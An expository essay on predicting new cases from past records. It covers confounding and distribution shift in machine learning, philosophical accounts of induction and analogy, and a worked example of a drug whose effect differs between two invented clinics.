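# Predicting from past cases when hidden factors differ: induction, analogy, confounding and distribution shift in AI systems

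## Predicting a new case from recorded ones

Prediction from past cases means estimating how a new situation will turn out from a record of earlier situations and their outcomes. Doctors do this when they expect a patient to recover because similar patients recovered, and insurers do it when they set a premium. Machine-learning systems do it with many more cases and much more detail about each one. Philosophers have discussed the practice as induction and analogy. Statisticians and epidemiologists have worked on a difficulty in it called confounding, and machine-learning researchers have worked on one called distribution shift. Much of this work concerns the same problem, which is that an unrecorded factor may have shaped the earlier outcomes and may be different in the new case.

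A *past case* is a recorded situation, including its features, what somebody did, and the outcome. The *target case* is the new situation whose outcome somebody wants to know. A *feature* is anything recorded about a case that a predictor may use, such as an age, a blood pressure, or the pixels of a scan. A *hidden factor* is a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the records.

Each case comes from an *environment*, which is a place, period or data source within which one can treat the distribution of all factors as fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) counts a particular hospital, time or study as an environment, and uses donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, to show why differences between environments matter. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil late, patients who receive it tend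 to have advanced disease. A model built on that clinic's records will therefore forecast severe dementia soon for anyone with a prescription, and will mostly be right. In a clinic that prescribes at the early signs, patients with a prescription have much milder disease, and the same model will forecast severe dementia soon for people who are still some way from it.

### Average-error training

To fit a predictor, a developer picks a family of candidate formulas (a neural network with adjustable weights is such a family) and a rule for scoring how wrong a prediction is. A computer then searches for the candidate with the smallest mean error over all the past cases. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation; *average-error training* is plainer and means the same thing. With features x and outcome y for each of n cases, the computer looks for the formula f that minimises

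(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Suppose 70 of 100 past patients with identical features recovered. Recovery counts as 1, any other outcome counts as 0, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Predicting 0.5 or 0.9 for all of them gives an average error of 0.25. Predicting 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. So with enough cases and a flexible enough family of functions, the output for any combination of features comes close to the recovery rate among past cases with that combination.

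How that rate came about doesn't affect the error, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example, Steve Horvath's "epigenetic clock", a formula that estimates a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. It performs remarkably well on many outside groups, but less well on some ethnicities absent from its training data. Age is elapsed time, so the marks don't cause it, and age plausibly affects the marks instead. This doesn't matter for estimating age, but the clock's accuracy gives no reason to think that altering the marks would slow ageing.

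Developers normally test a predictor on cases held back at random from the same collection as its training cases. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which cases of each kind occur in the data a system learned from. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a good test result guarantees average performance on future cases from that distribution. It does not guarantee performance on any other distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that this limit is true by definition, because every error in the average comes from the training distribution.

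The "average" can mislead even about the home data when the developer pools them from several environments, as is usual. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated data in which an outcome depends on one recorded feature and one hidden factor whose typical level differs between environments. Within every environment the outcome rises with the feature. The straight line with the smallest mean error on the pooled data nevertheless slopes downwards, which is the wrong direction for every environment.

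### Three questions that one set of records seems to answer

People bring at least three questions to a file of past cases, often without noticing which one they are asking:

- What outcome should one expect if practice stays as it was?
- What does an action do, in the place the records come from?
- What does the action do in a new place, or in the same place later?

Training a model to minimize average error works well for predicting what will happen if practice stays the same. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this the risk "under current care" in *The risks of risk assessment*. The forecast reflects all past treatment decisions, including those doctors made after the moment of prediction. It is useful for planning care or telling a patient what to prepare for, but problems arise when someone uses it to change the care.

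In the best-known case, researchers built a model to predict the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could safely stay at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. This was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients intensively. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk down. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a subtler form of the same defect. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored statins that patients began during those ten years. Someone may therefore score low because similar people went on to take statins, and a low score for that reason does not justify withholding the drug.

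A model can also remain accurate while decisions based on it cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a group of patients who historically received worse care. An accurate model predicts bad outcomes for them. If clinicians then withhold an effective treatment because they expect it to be futile, the patients do badly, and the model still appears accurate when it is checked later.

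Predicting what an action would do, even in the same place, requires a different kind of prediction, which van Geloven and colleagues call a prediction under intervention. They illustrate the difference with a model that its developers fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This drop is not a reason to stop the medication. It probably arises because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, both led doctors to prescribe the medication and raised the risk. The 8% describes women who were not taking the medication, and they may differ from a woman who stops taking it.

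Making a prediction under intervention from ordinary records is possible but difficult. *From algorithms to action* (2022) says it requires explicit assumptions about what influences both treatment and outcome, data on all of those influences, and often more complex statistics. A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance, avoids most of these requirements, but it measures the effect on its own participants. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials tend to have strict entry criteria and few participants. Patients at another hospital may differ from them in ways that determine whether the treatment works.

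### Two clinics

An invented example helps separate the three questions. An old clinic has years of records on a drug. Half its patients are robust and half are frail, but the records show only whether each patient got the drug and whether they recovered. A new clinic wants to use these records. Its doctors prescribe the drug in the same way, and robust and frail patients respond to it as they did in the old clinic. The only difference is that the new clinic has many more robust patients.

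| | Robust patients | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, old clinic | 50% | 50% |
| Share of patients, new clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Share who get the drug, both clinics | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery with the drug | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery without the drug | 90% | 30% |

The drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 points among robust patients and raises it by 20 among frail ones. The doctors tend to give it to the robust patients, whom it harms, rather than the frail ones, whom it helps, perhaps because they fear that frail patients will not tolerate the side effects. Suppose also that, within each group, who gets the drug is unrelated to who would recover.

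In the old clinic's records, the recovery rate was 32 percentage points higher among patients who got the drug than among those who didn't, largely because the drug went to people who were likely to recover anyway. A large enough randomised trial there would show that the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 points. In the new clinic, giving the drug to everybody rather than nobody would lower the rate by 7 points, because nine in ten patients there belong to the group it harms.

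In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(drug) means that somebody sets the treatment from outside, whatever the patient is like. The three answers are then three different quantities:

- P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = +32 points, old clinic
- P(recovery | do(drug)) − P(recovery | do(no drug)) = +5 points, old clinic
- P(recovery | do(drug)) − P(recovery | do(no drug)) = −7 points, new clinic

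The vertical bar in the top line only selects patients from the file, so that line gives an *association*, the difference in outcomes between cases with and without the action. The other two lines give an *effect*, the difference that changing the action and nothing else would make.

The past association of +32 differs from the drug's effect of −7 in the new clinic for two reasons. First, frailty influenced both who got the drug and who recovered, so the association did not measure the drug's effect even in the past cases. This makes frailty an *unobserved confounder*. Second, frailty is also an *effect modifier*, because the size and even the sign of the drug's effect depend on it. The new clinic has a different share of frail patients, so the drug's effect there differs from its effect in the past cases.

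Either problem can occur without the other, even though one variable causes both here. If the old clinic's doctors had used coin tosses to decide who got the drug, their records would have shown the true effect of +5, but the effect at the new clinic would still have been −7. If the drug had instead added the same number of points for everyone, its effect would have been the same at any clinic, whatever the mix of patients, but the records could still have been badly confounded. I suspect most readers of medical evidence find it harder to accept that a past effect may not carry over, because a perfect experiment doesn't prevent this. A trial with a million patients at the old clinic would measure the +5 very precisely, but that figure would still be wrong for the new clinic.

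The usual test, which uses cases held back at random from the old clinic's file, does not detect either. Those cases have the same share of frail patients and reflect the same prescribing habits as the rest of the file, so a predictor fitted to the rest will do well on them.

### Missing from the records, or recorded and unused

In the example, the file does not record frailty. If a nurse had recorded it in a column that the fitted formula ignored, the formula would be just as wrong in the new clinic, so its predictions alone would not show whether the file contained the factor. But with that column, an analyst could split the old cases by frailty and find the four recovery rates in the table.

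D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In what they call a structural failure, the predictor that does best on the training distribution must rely on a misleading feature. Their example is a system that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink, because dermatologists had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Those judgements may draw on information that the photographs lack, so the ink improves the predictions, and a system that ignored it would score worse in testing. But when the system was used to inform a diagnosis, the ink would not be there.

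*Underspecification*, by contrast, means that many predictors score about equally well on the held-back cases but behave differently elsewhere. The photographs or files may contain everything needed for a sound prediction, but the training data do not separate the sound predictor from the others, so training produces one of them more or less by accident. One can distinguish the two problems by training the same system several times, changing only the random numbers it starts from, and testing each copy on cases unlike the training data. A structural failure should appear as the same defect in every copy, whereas under underspecification the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found such disagreement in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

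Chance only partly determines which of several recorded features a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, while its colour only correlated with the answer in much of the training data. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape, although the images showed the shape in both cases.

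Their explanation treats a predictor as a way of compressing the data. The total cost of a rule, in bits, is

L + N × D,

where L is the length of the shortest description of the rule, N the number of training cases, and D the extra bits per case that its inaccuracy costs. To put invented numbers on it, let a colour rule have L = 200 and D = 0.5, and a shape rule L = 2,000 and D = 0.2. Colour is cheaper up to 6,000 cases and shape is cheaper beyond. Across the configurations that Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted switching point and the observed one had a correlation of 0.976. This is a controlled task with features that separate neatly, and even there the networks changed over gradually where the theory has a sharp jump. Nor did more data always favour the shape. When the images also carried complicated watermarks that gave away both the environment and the answer, large training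 sets moved the networks from shape to watermark.

A network's design also affects which features it relies on. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the training images were collages of two tiles, either of which was enough to predict the label. A standard network was prone to relying on the simpler tile as a shortcut. Changing the activation function, the operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, could lead the network to rely on either tile.

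If a predictor ignores a recorded factor, the developer can add cases, alter the network or put the column into the formula by hand. None of these fixes helps with the old clinic's file as it stands, because many different combinations of frailty, prescribing and response would have produced the same entries for drug and recovery. Someone would have had to examine the patients to learn which combination was the real one.

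## Induction: what must stay the same for the past to be a guide

Suppose the old clinic's file recorded frailty and everything else that affects recovery for every patient. Using it to predict a new patient's recovery would still require assuming that new patients respond as the old ones did. The old cases alone can't establish this, because they include no new patients. Philosophers call the step from observed to unobserved cases *induction*. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument, in 1739 and again in 1748, that no reasoning supports this step.

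### Hume's argument

Hume's example is bread. All the bread a person has eaten so far has been nourishing, so the person expects the next loaf to nourish too. The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his case against this inference in eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, which means that it uses reasoning alone, or probable, which means that it relies on experience.
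2. The inference about the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This is the *uniformity principle*.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only a claim whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, because nature could conceivably change its course. So no demonstrative argument supports the principle.
5. Every probable argument for the principle presupposes the principle.
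6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose it. So no probable argument supports the principle either.
7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.
8. Without such a chain, the inference is unjustified.

Hume illustrates the demonstrative kind in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* with the fact that three times five equals half of thirty. Anyone can work this out by thought alone, whatever the world contains, unlike the fact that bread will nourish or that a drug will help.

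Most people want to object to step 5 or 6 because induction has worked well so far. Some philosophers defend this answer by saying that it uses induction as a rule without assuming as a premise that induction is reliable, and that only assuming the premise would be viciously circular. But bad rules pass the same test. Wesley Salmon imagined someone who always expects the opposite of what has usually happened. This person's predictions have mostly failed, so the rule implies that they will succeed from now on. David Papineau, who defends the circular argument, concedes that it can't persuade a sceptic and values it as a check that our beliefs are consistent. That seems a fair estimate, but it doesn't answer Hume's argument.

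Hume thought that custom leads people to make predictions, and he did not suggest that they stop. Some scholars read him as ending at step 7, with a claim about psychology rather than justification. Step 2 is the most useful part of the argument for anyone making a prediction, because it leads them to ask what exactly has to stay the same.

### Reichenbach's bet on the long run

Hans Reichenbach accepted that Hume's argument was unanswerable and looked for a weaker defence of induction. He compared it to operating on a dying man when the surgeon doesn't know whether the operation will work but knows that nothing else could.

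His version concerns frequencies. The *straight rule* is to predict that, if an event has happened m times in n cases, its frequency will stay close to m/n as more cases come in. The world may be so disorderly that the frequency never settles. But if it does approach a limit, then by the definition of a limit, a person who keeps following the straight rule will eventually make predictions that stay as close to that limit as anyone likes.

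"Enough cases" can be a very large number. Say that the old clinic has run a trial with 7,000 patients on the drug and 7,000 without it, and that the drug raised the recovery rate by 5 points. The new clinic, where the drug lowers the rate by 7 points, now runs the same trial and adds its patients to the same totals. With m new patients in each group, the difference in the pooled recovery rates is

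(7,000 × 5 − m × 7) / (7,000 + m) points.

This stays positive until m reaches 5,000, so a doctor who applies the straight rule to the totals will keep believing that the drug helps until 5,000 patients at the new clinic have taken it. Reichenbach's guarantee still holds, because the pooled figure eventually approaches −7.

The straight rule is also not the only rule with this guarantee. Someone who predicts a frequency of 100% for the first million cases, whatever happens in them, and then switches to the straight rule will find the limit just as surely. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler and, he thought, less risky. Marc Lange also objected that the defence assumes nothing is lost by trying. Reichenbach advised a fisherman in unknown waters to cast his net because he had nothing to lose, but a clinic that tries a harmful drug hurts its patients.

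Gerhard Schurz's more recent defence, in the same spirit, applies induction to methods of prediction rather than to events. He averages the forecasts of all available methods, giving more weight to those that have done better. Mathematicians have proved that, with finitely many methods, the average's success rate approaches that of the best method in the long run, whatever the events turn out to be. They can also bound how far it falls short in the meantime. This improves on Reichenbach, but it only guarantees success relative to the available methods, and even the best of them will be wrong if they all project the old clinic's figures onto the new one.

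### Norton's local facts

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, rejects step 2. He holds that induction has no single underlying principle and no universal rules, and that particular facts about the subject justify each inference. For example, inferring that a place will have snowy winters because its past winters were snowy is reasonable if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming. The inference is worded the same way in both cases, so its wording can't be what makes it good.

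For Norton, whether an inference is licensed also doesn't depend on what the person believes. Two doctors might each read about the old clinic's trial and expect the drug to raise recovery by 5 points among their own patients. Half of the first doctor's patients are frail, and a tenth of the second doctor's are. Both reason the same way from the same evidence, but only the first has a fact that licenses the conclusion.

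If every induction relies on its own local fact, Hume's circle disappears, because nobody is using a principle to support itself. But a regress remains. Somebody must have learned that the climate is stable, presumably by another induction, which relied on some further fact. John Worrall objected that the regress has to stop somewhere, and that general claims must enter at some point without support. Thomas Kelly asked about the moment just before anyone had any inductive knowledge. People would then know only what they had observed, so they would have no general fact to license the first induction.

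Norton replies that people start by adopting the fact they need as a hypothesis. They must later find evidence for it or give up what they inferred from it. In a mature science, the resulting claims support each other in many directions. For example, Einstein's E = mc² merged the conservation of energy with the conservation of mass, so the chemists' evidence for one now also supports the other. Norton accepts that some of this support is circular but denies that the circles do harm, since they neither produce contradictions nor leave matters open in the way that Salmon's perverse rule does.

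A determined sceptic will probably not be satisfied, because each later check relies on a further factual assumption that could also be false. Elliott Sober, who had a similar idea before Norton, thought that Hume's sceptical conclusion still held. But Norton's account is better guidance than Reichenbach's for people making predictions. It gives the new clinic's doctors something they can investigate, namely whether their patients are like the old ones in the ways that matter for this drug.

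In *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, the psychologists Ichien and Cheng describe one kind of fact that could justify predicting from past cases. People always observe the outcome of all the causes present, so they have to separate the contribution of the cause they care about from that of the background. Ichien and Cheng argue that this can yield usable knowledge only on the assumption that some causes work the same way where people apply the knowledge as where they learned it. This assumption, which they call *causal invariance*, is much weaker than assuming that the future generally resembles the past. In the two clinics, it holds for robust patients and for frail patients taken separately, although the overall recovery rates differ.

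### Grue, and a drug that helps only in the old clinic

Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that "the future resembles the past" is not even a definite claim until somebody adds in which respect. He invented a word to make the point. Choose a future time t. An object is *grue* if

- somebody observes it before t and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before t and it is blue.

An emerald can be grue without changing colour. All the emeralds people have examined so far are green, and because they were examined before t, they are also grue. "All observed emeralds have been green, so all emeralds are green" has the same form as "all observed emeralds have been grue, so all emeralds are grue". But by the first inference, an emerald first observed after t will be green, and by the second it will be blue.

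The clinics give a less artificial case. Consider two hypotheses about the drug:

- Giving the drug to everybody raises the recovery rate at any clinic.
- Giving the drug to everybody raises the recovery rate at the old clinic and lowers it elsewhere.

Every record from the old clinic, including the results of a perfect trial, fits both hypotheses equally well. Adding more of these records doesn't help us choose between them, just as looking at more emeralds before t doesn't help us choose between "green" and "grue".

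The second hypothesis gives the correct answer for the new clinic, even though it mentions a particular place. The clinic's name stands in for a hidden factor, the patients' frailty, because the drug helps frail patients and harms robust ones. Stated in terms of frailty, the hypothesis mentions no place and no longer looks strange. John Foster argued that a law restricted to one period is more mysterious than a law that always holds, and similar reasoning would count against the second hypothesis. But odd-looking restrictions to a time or place may stand in for a hidden factor, so always dismissing them would sometimes mean rejecting a true hypothesis.

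### Exchangeability

The statistician Bruno de Finetti found a precise way to express that cases are alike for the purpose of prediction. Cases are *exchangeable* for someone if the probability that person gives to a set of outcomes doesn't depend on which case had which outcome. For three patients, "recovers, recovers, doesn't" must be exactly as probable as "doesn't, recovers, recovers". In symbols,

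P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n))

for every reordering π of the n outcomes.

De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable must predict as if each case were an independent draw with the same unknown success rate θ, about which the person is uncertain. The probability of a particular sequence with k successes in n cases is then

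∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where μ describes how probable the person finds each value of θ beforehand. If all values are equally probable, the chance that the next case is a success comes to (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Laplace had already found. After 65 recoveries among 100 patients it gives 66/102, or about 65%.

Henderson notes that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. It turns a vague assumption into one that people can test against what they know. It doesn't answer Hume, though, because the theorem gives no reason to treat any actual cases as exchangeable.

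Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick applied the idea to medical records in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981). They held that a doctor with a new patient should ask which past patients this one is exchangeable with, and use their recovery rate. For someone who knows the figures for the two clinics, an old and a new patient who both receive the drug in a trial are not exchangeable, because the old patient recovers with probability 65% and the new one with probability 77%. The chance that only the old patient recovers is 0.65 × 0.23, about 15%, while the chance that only the new one does is 0.35 × 0.77, about 27%. Old and new patients are exchangeable only given frailty. If the doctor knows that both patients are frail, each has a 50% chance of recovery, and if the doctor knows that both are robust, each has an 80% chance, so swapping them makes no difference in either case.

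Lindley and Novick also showed that choosing the right grouping takes knowledge that isn't in the table of numbers. In their medical example, 50% of treated patients recovered against 40% of untreated ones, but the treatment did worse among men (60% against 70%) and among women (20% against 30%). They advised against the treatment, because a new patient is either a man or a woman. They then relabelled the same numbers as two varieties of plant, with high or low yield in place of recovery and tall or short in place of sex. For the plants, the overall figures were the right guide, because a plant's variety affects how tall it grows and the farmer has to choose the variety before it grows.

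### No free lunch

No learning method, however clever, can do without such knowledge, as shown by the *no-free-lunch* theorems that David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s. In a simple version, there are a finite number of kinds of case, and an unknown rule assigns each kind an outcome of 0 or 1. A learning method is given the outcomes for some kinds and predicts the outcomes for the others. Averaged over all possible rules, with equal weight on each, every method gets exactly half of the unseen kinds wrong.

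The proof pairs up the rules that fit the records. For any unseen kind, each rule that gives it a 1 is paired with one that gives it a 0 and agrees everywhere else, so any prediction for that kind is right under half of these rules. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of patient. If the records cover six of them, four rules remain for the other two. Whatever the predictions for those two kinds, both are right under one rule, only one is right under two of the rules, and neither is right under the fourth.

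The theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule, which is a very strong assumption. It amounts to deciding the outcome of each unseen kind of case by a separate coin toss, so the past would carry no information about it. The theorem therefore does not imply that all learning methods are equally good in practice. People who treat cases as exchangeable usually make a quite different assumption. After five recoveries in five cases, Laplace's formula puts the chance of a sixth at 6/7. Someone who gives every sequence of outcomes the same probability must put it at 1/2, even after five million recoveries.

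The theorem shows that a method's success on unseen kinds of cases must come from a match between the method and the world, which no analysis of the records can replace. It does not cover new cases of a kind already in the records.

### Inductive bias

A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever it adds to the data to reach a prediction. In *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) define it as the assumptions or prior conditions that a model or a person relies on when meeting unseen items. They add that a universal inductive bias is hard to find in deep learning and that success depends on choosing one that suits the task.

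One of their examples is a puzzle about lists of numbers. Suppose the only clue is that [5, 9] becomes [9, 5]. The rule might be to swap the first and last numbers, to reverse the list, or to sort it from high to low. A second clue, that [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] becomes [5, 2, 3, 4, 1], rules out reversing and sorting. But both clues also fit the rule "swap the first and last numbers, unless the list has more than a hundred numbers", which most solvers never consider. Ignoring that rule is a sensible bias for puzzles that people write for each other.

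The economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2009), in *A Unified Model of Induction*, give a simple formal picture. A reasoner starts with a weight on every hypothesis, drops hypotheses that observations refute, and scores each possible next outcome y by

score(y) = the sum of the weights of the remaining hypotheses that allow y,

leaving out those that allow every outcome. Dropping hypotheses is the only learning that takes place. For every surviving hypothesis that leads to one prediction there is another that leads to a different one, so the starting weights have to do the rest. Suppose a doctor puts 99 times as much weight on "the drug helps everywhere" as on "the drug helps in the old clinic only". Records from the old clinic refute neither, so the ratio is still 99 to 1 after ten patients or ten million. The doctor's confidence about the new clinic was there from the start.

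Gilboa and colleagues show that a reasoner who gives even a little weight to analogies between pairs of cases will, under fairly general conditions, eventually rely almost entirely on them. This happens because analogies lose weight much more slowly than hypotheses that spell out the whole course of events, which lose it exponentially. The result changes if the reasoner already knows something about the process that produces the events.

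A neural network's bias toward some hypotheses over others comes from its design, its starting values and the procedure that adjusts it, rather than from explicit weights that someone writes down. Marty and colleagues used coloured digits to measure one such bias, a preference for rules with short descriptions. Whether this preference helps or harms prediction depends on whether the simple rule also holds in the target cases.

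### Neural networks outside the range of their data

The bias is easiest to see when the input is far from the training data. Many networks use artificial neurons called ReLUs, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. A network made only of these neurons and weighted sums computes a function with finitely many straight pieces. If the input moves away from the data along a straight line in any direction, it eventually crosses the last boundary between pieces, and from there on the output follows a straight line.

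*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), by Keyulu Xu and colleagues, reports experiments in which trained ReLU networks became nearly linear a short distance outside the training range. Suppose a network has learned y = x² between −2 and 2, and beyond 2 it continues with the slope at that edge, which is 4. At x = 10 it outputs 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, but the right answer is 100. If the true relationship is linear and the training data cover enough directions, linear extrapolation gives good predictions.

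Xu and colleagues also proved results of this kind for a simplified form of training in which the network's internal features barely change. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems from this setting may not explain networks that learn new features, as most useful networks do.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), by Katie Kang and colleagues, reports a different pattern for images and other inputs with very many dimensions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant, the single answer that would have had the lowest average error in training if the network had ignored its input. Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so constants it learned in training dominate the output. For a network that predicts recovery from the old clinic's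 records, that constant would be 58%, the overall recovery rate there. That prediction would be too low for the new clinic, where the overall rate is 77%, even though it might look cautious.

Neither pattern holds for all neural networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually rescale their internal values to a standard size just before computing the output. This keeps the output within fixed limits, so it can't keep rising or falling at a steady rate forever. How a network extrapolates therefore depends on choices its developers often make for other reasons.

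The records from both clinics have one feature, whether the patient got the drug, and it takes the same two values in each. A network that has learned the old clinic's records perfectly will predict a 42% chance of recovery for a new patient who didn't get the drug, but in the new clinic 72% of such patients recover. A check for unusual inputs would miss this error, because the input is within the range of the old data.

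## Analogy: when likeness to a past case supports a prediction

A doctor at the new clinic could also do without recovery rates and fitted formulas. She could look for one past patient who closely resembles the patient in front of her and expect the same outcome. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. In the terms used so far, the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) is:

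1. The past case and the target case are alike in certain known respects.
2. The past case had some further feature, such as a recovery.
3. So the target case will have that feature too, or one like it.

As with any induction, the conclusion can be false when both premises are true. But an analogy can rest on a single case, because its support comes from what that case shares with the target and not from the number of cases. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, resembled morphine chemically and made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. From this resemblance to a single drug, Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

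Philosophers disagree about which kind of inference is more basic. Rudolf Carnap gave priority to counting. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, describes Carnap's formula for the probability that the next case has a certain outcome, after s cases of which m had it:

(m + λγ) / (s + λ).

Here γ is a starting guess and λ is the number of imaginary cases the guess counts as. Laplace's formula is the version with γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. Analogy can affect only the starting guess, so it matters less as cases come in. Suppose a doctor guesses a recovery rate of 80% based on a similar drug, and gives this guess the weight of ten patients. After 65 recoveries in 100 patients the formula gives 66.4%, and after 6,500 in 10,000 it gives 65.0%.

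John Maynard Keynes held the opposite view, that a further case is useful only because it probably differs from the earlier ones in some way, and so helps to show that the difference doesn't matter. A case that matches an earlier one in every relevant circumstance adds nothing. On this view, the new clinic may learn less from thousands of the old clinic's patients than from a few hundred patients from many different clinics, because the old clinic's patients all share whatever is peculiar to that place. Pietsch sides with Keynes, which seems right for predictions about a new environment.

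### Which likenesses count

Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because many likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion and the count depends on which properties are listed. John Stuart Mill relied on such a count when he proposed that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in any other property is 0.9.

Some similarities to a past case count against a prediction. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Present-day Mars therefore resembles Antarctica more closely, yet ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold makes life less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical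 inference.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed looking at two sorts of relation. *Horizontal* relations are the likenesses and differences between the two cases, and *vertical* relations connect the features within each case. She set three conditions for an acceptable analogy:

- The two cases share some observable properties.
- In the past case, the shared features are causally related to the feature that somebody wants to predict, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target.
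- Nobody has shown that the cases differ in an essential property or causal relation.

The causal condition is too strict, although it explains why nine shared features can be worthless and a tenth decisive. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but the argument was still good enough to justify an experiment to test the prediction. Hesse's third condition has a different problem because it classifies differences as essential or not regardless of what is being predicted. A patient's frailty, for example, matters a great deal when predicting whether the drug will work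 but is irrelevant to predicting their blood group.

Paul Bartha's *articulation model* of 2010 deals with both problems. He starts with the vertical relations and asks for two things:

- **Prior association:** in the past case, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the feature to be predicted. It can be a causal relation, a strong correlation or even a mathematical proof.
- **Potential for generalisation:** there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference stands in the way.

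The connection determines which features are critical. For example, among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that among all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would test this guess by listing what a particular proof of the rectangle result uses, then checking whether anything on the list is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. Other differences between rectangles and boxes don't matter.

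For the two clinics, the prior association is the 5-point benefit in the old clinic's trial. If the doctors know that the benefit depends on frailty, the share of frail patients is a critical feature. The clinics differ in that share, so the analogy fails Bartha's test, which is the right result.

### A critical difference that nobody recorded

If the doctors don't know about frailty, the same analogy passes Bartha's test, which excludes only known critical differences. Pietsch's condition for a predictive analogy is stronger because it covers every difference, whether or not anybody has noticed it. He proposes that the prediction holds if the differences between the cases are causally irrelevant to it. Roughly, a circumstance is irrelevant if changing it, against the given background, would not change the outcome.

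People can check Bartha's condition, but whether their prediction comes true depends on something closer to Pietsch's. A hidden factor can satisfy Bartha's condition and violate Pietsch's. The argument's premises are then still true, and its lists of known likenesses and differences are unchanged.

Bartha claims that his conditions make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate, not that they make it probable. An analogy can't support much more than that when relevant factors may be missing. The old trial gives the new clinic good reason to test the drug, but little reason to promise its patients 5 extra points.

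An analogy can be conclusive if the complete list of relevant factors is known. Davies and Russell call such a list a *determination rule*. If a used car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, it follows logically that two cars that match on all six have the same value. In the invented clinics, the drug and frailty together determine a patient's chance of recovery. Medical researchers rarely have a complete list, and they test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted.

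### Similarity as a formula

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turned reasoning from similar cases into a rule for choosing what to do. The value of an action a in the present problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum runs over the past cases in which somebody took that action. In each of them, q is the problem that the person faced, r is the result, u(r) measures how good the result was, and s(p, q) measures how similar the two problems are. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. Probabilities don't appear anywhere.

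Because U is a sum and not an average, the choice of zero for u matters. The zero works as an *aspiration level*, so results above it count in favour of an action and results below it count against. An untried action scores zero, so a person whose usual action keeps giving results above the aspiration level has no reason to try anything else.

In a file of 100 patients from the old clinic, in the proportions given earlier, 50 got the drug and 37 of them recovered. Of the 50 who didn't get it, 21 recovered. The file records nothing about the patients before treatment, so every past patient is equally similar to the new one, with s = 1. If a recovery counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, then U(drug) = 37 and U(no drug) = 21. The rule therefore selects the drug, although nine in ten patients at the new clinic would do better without it.

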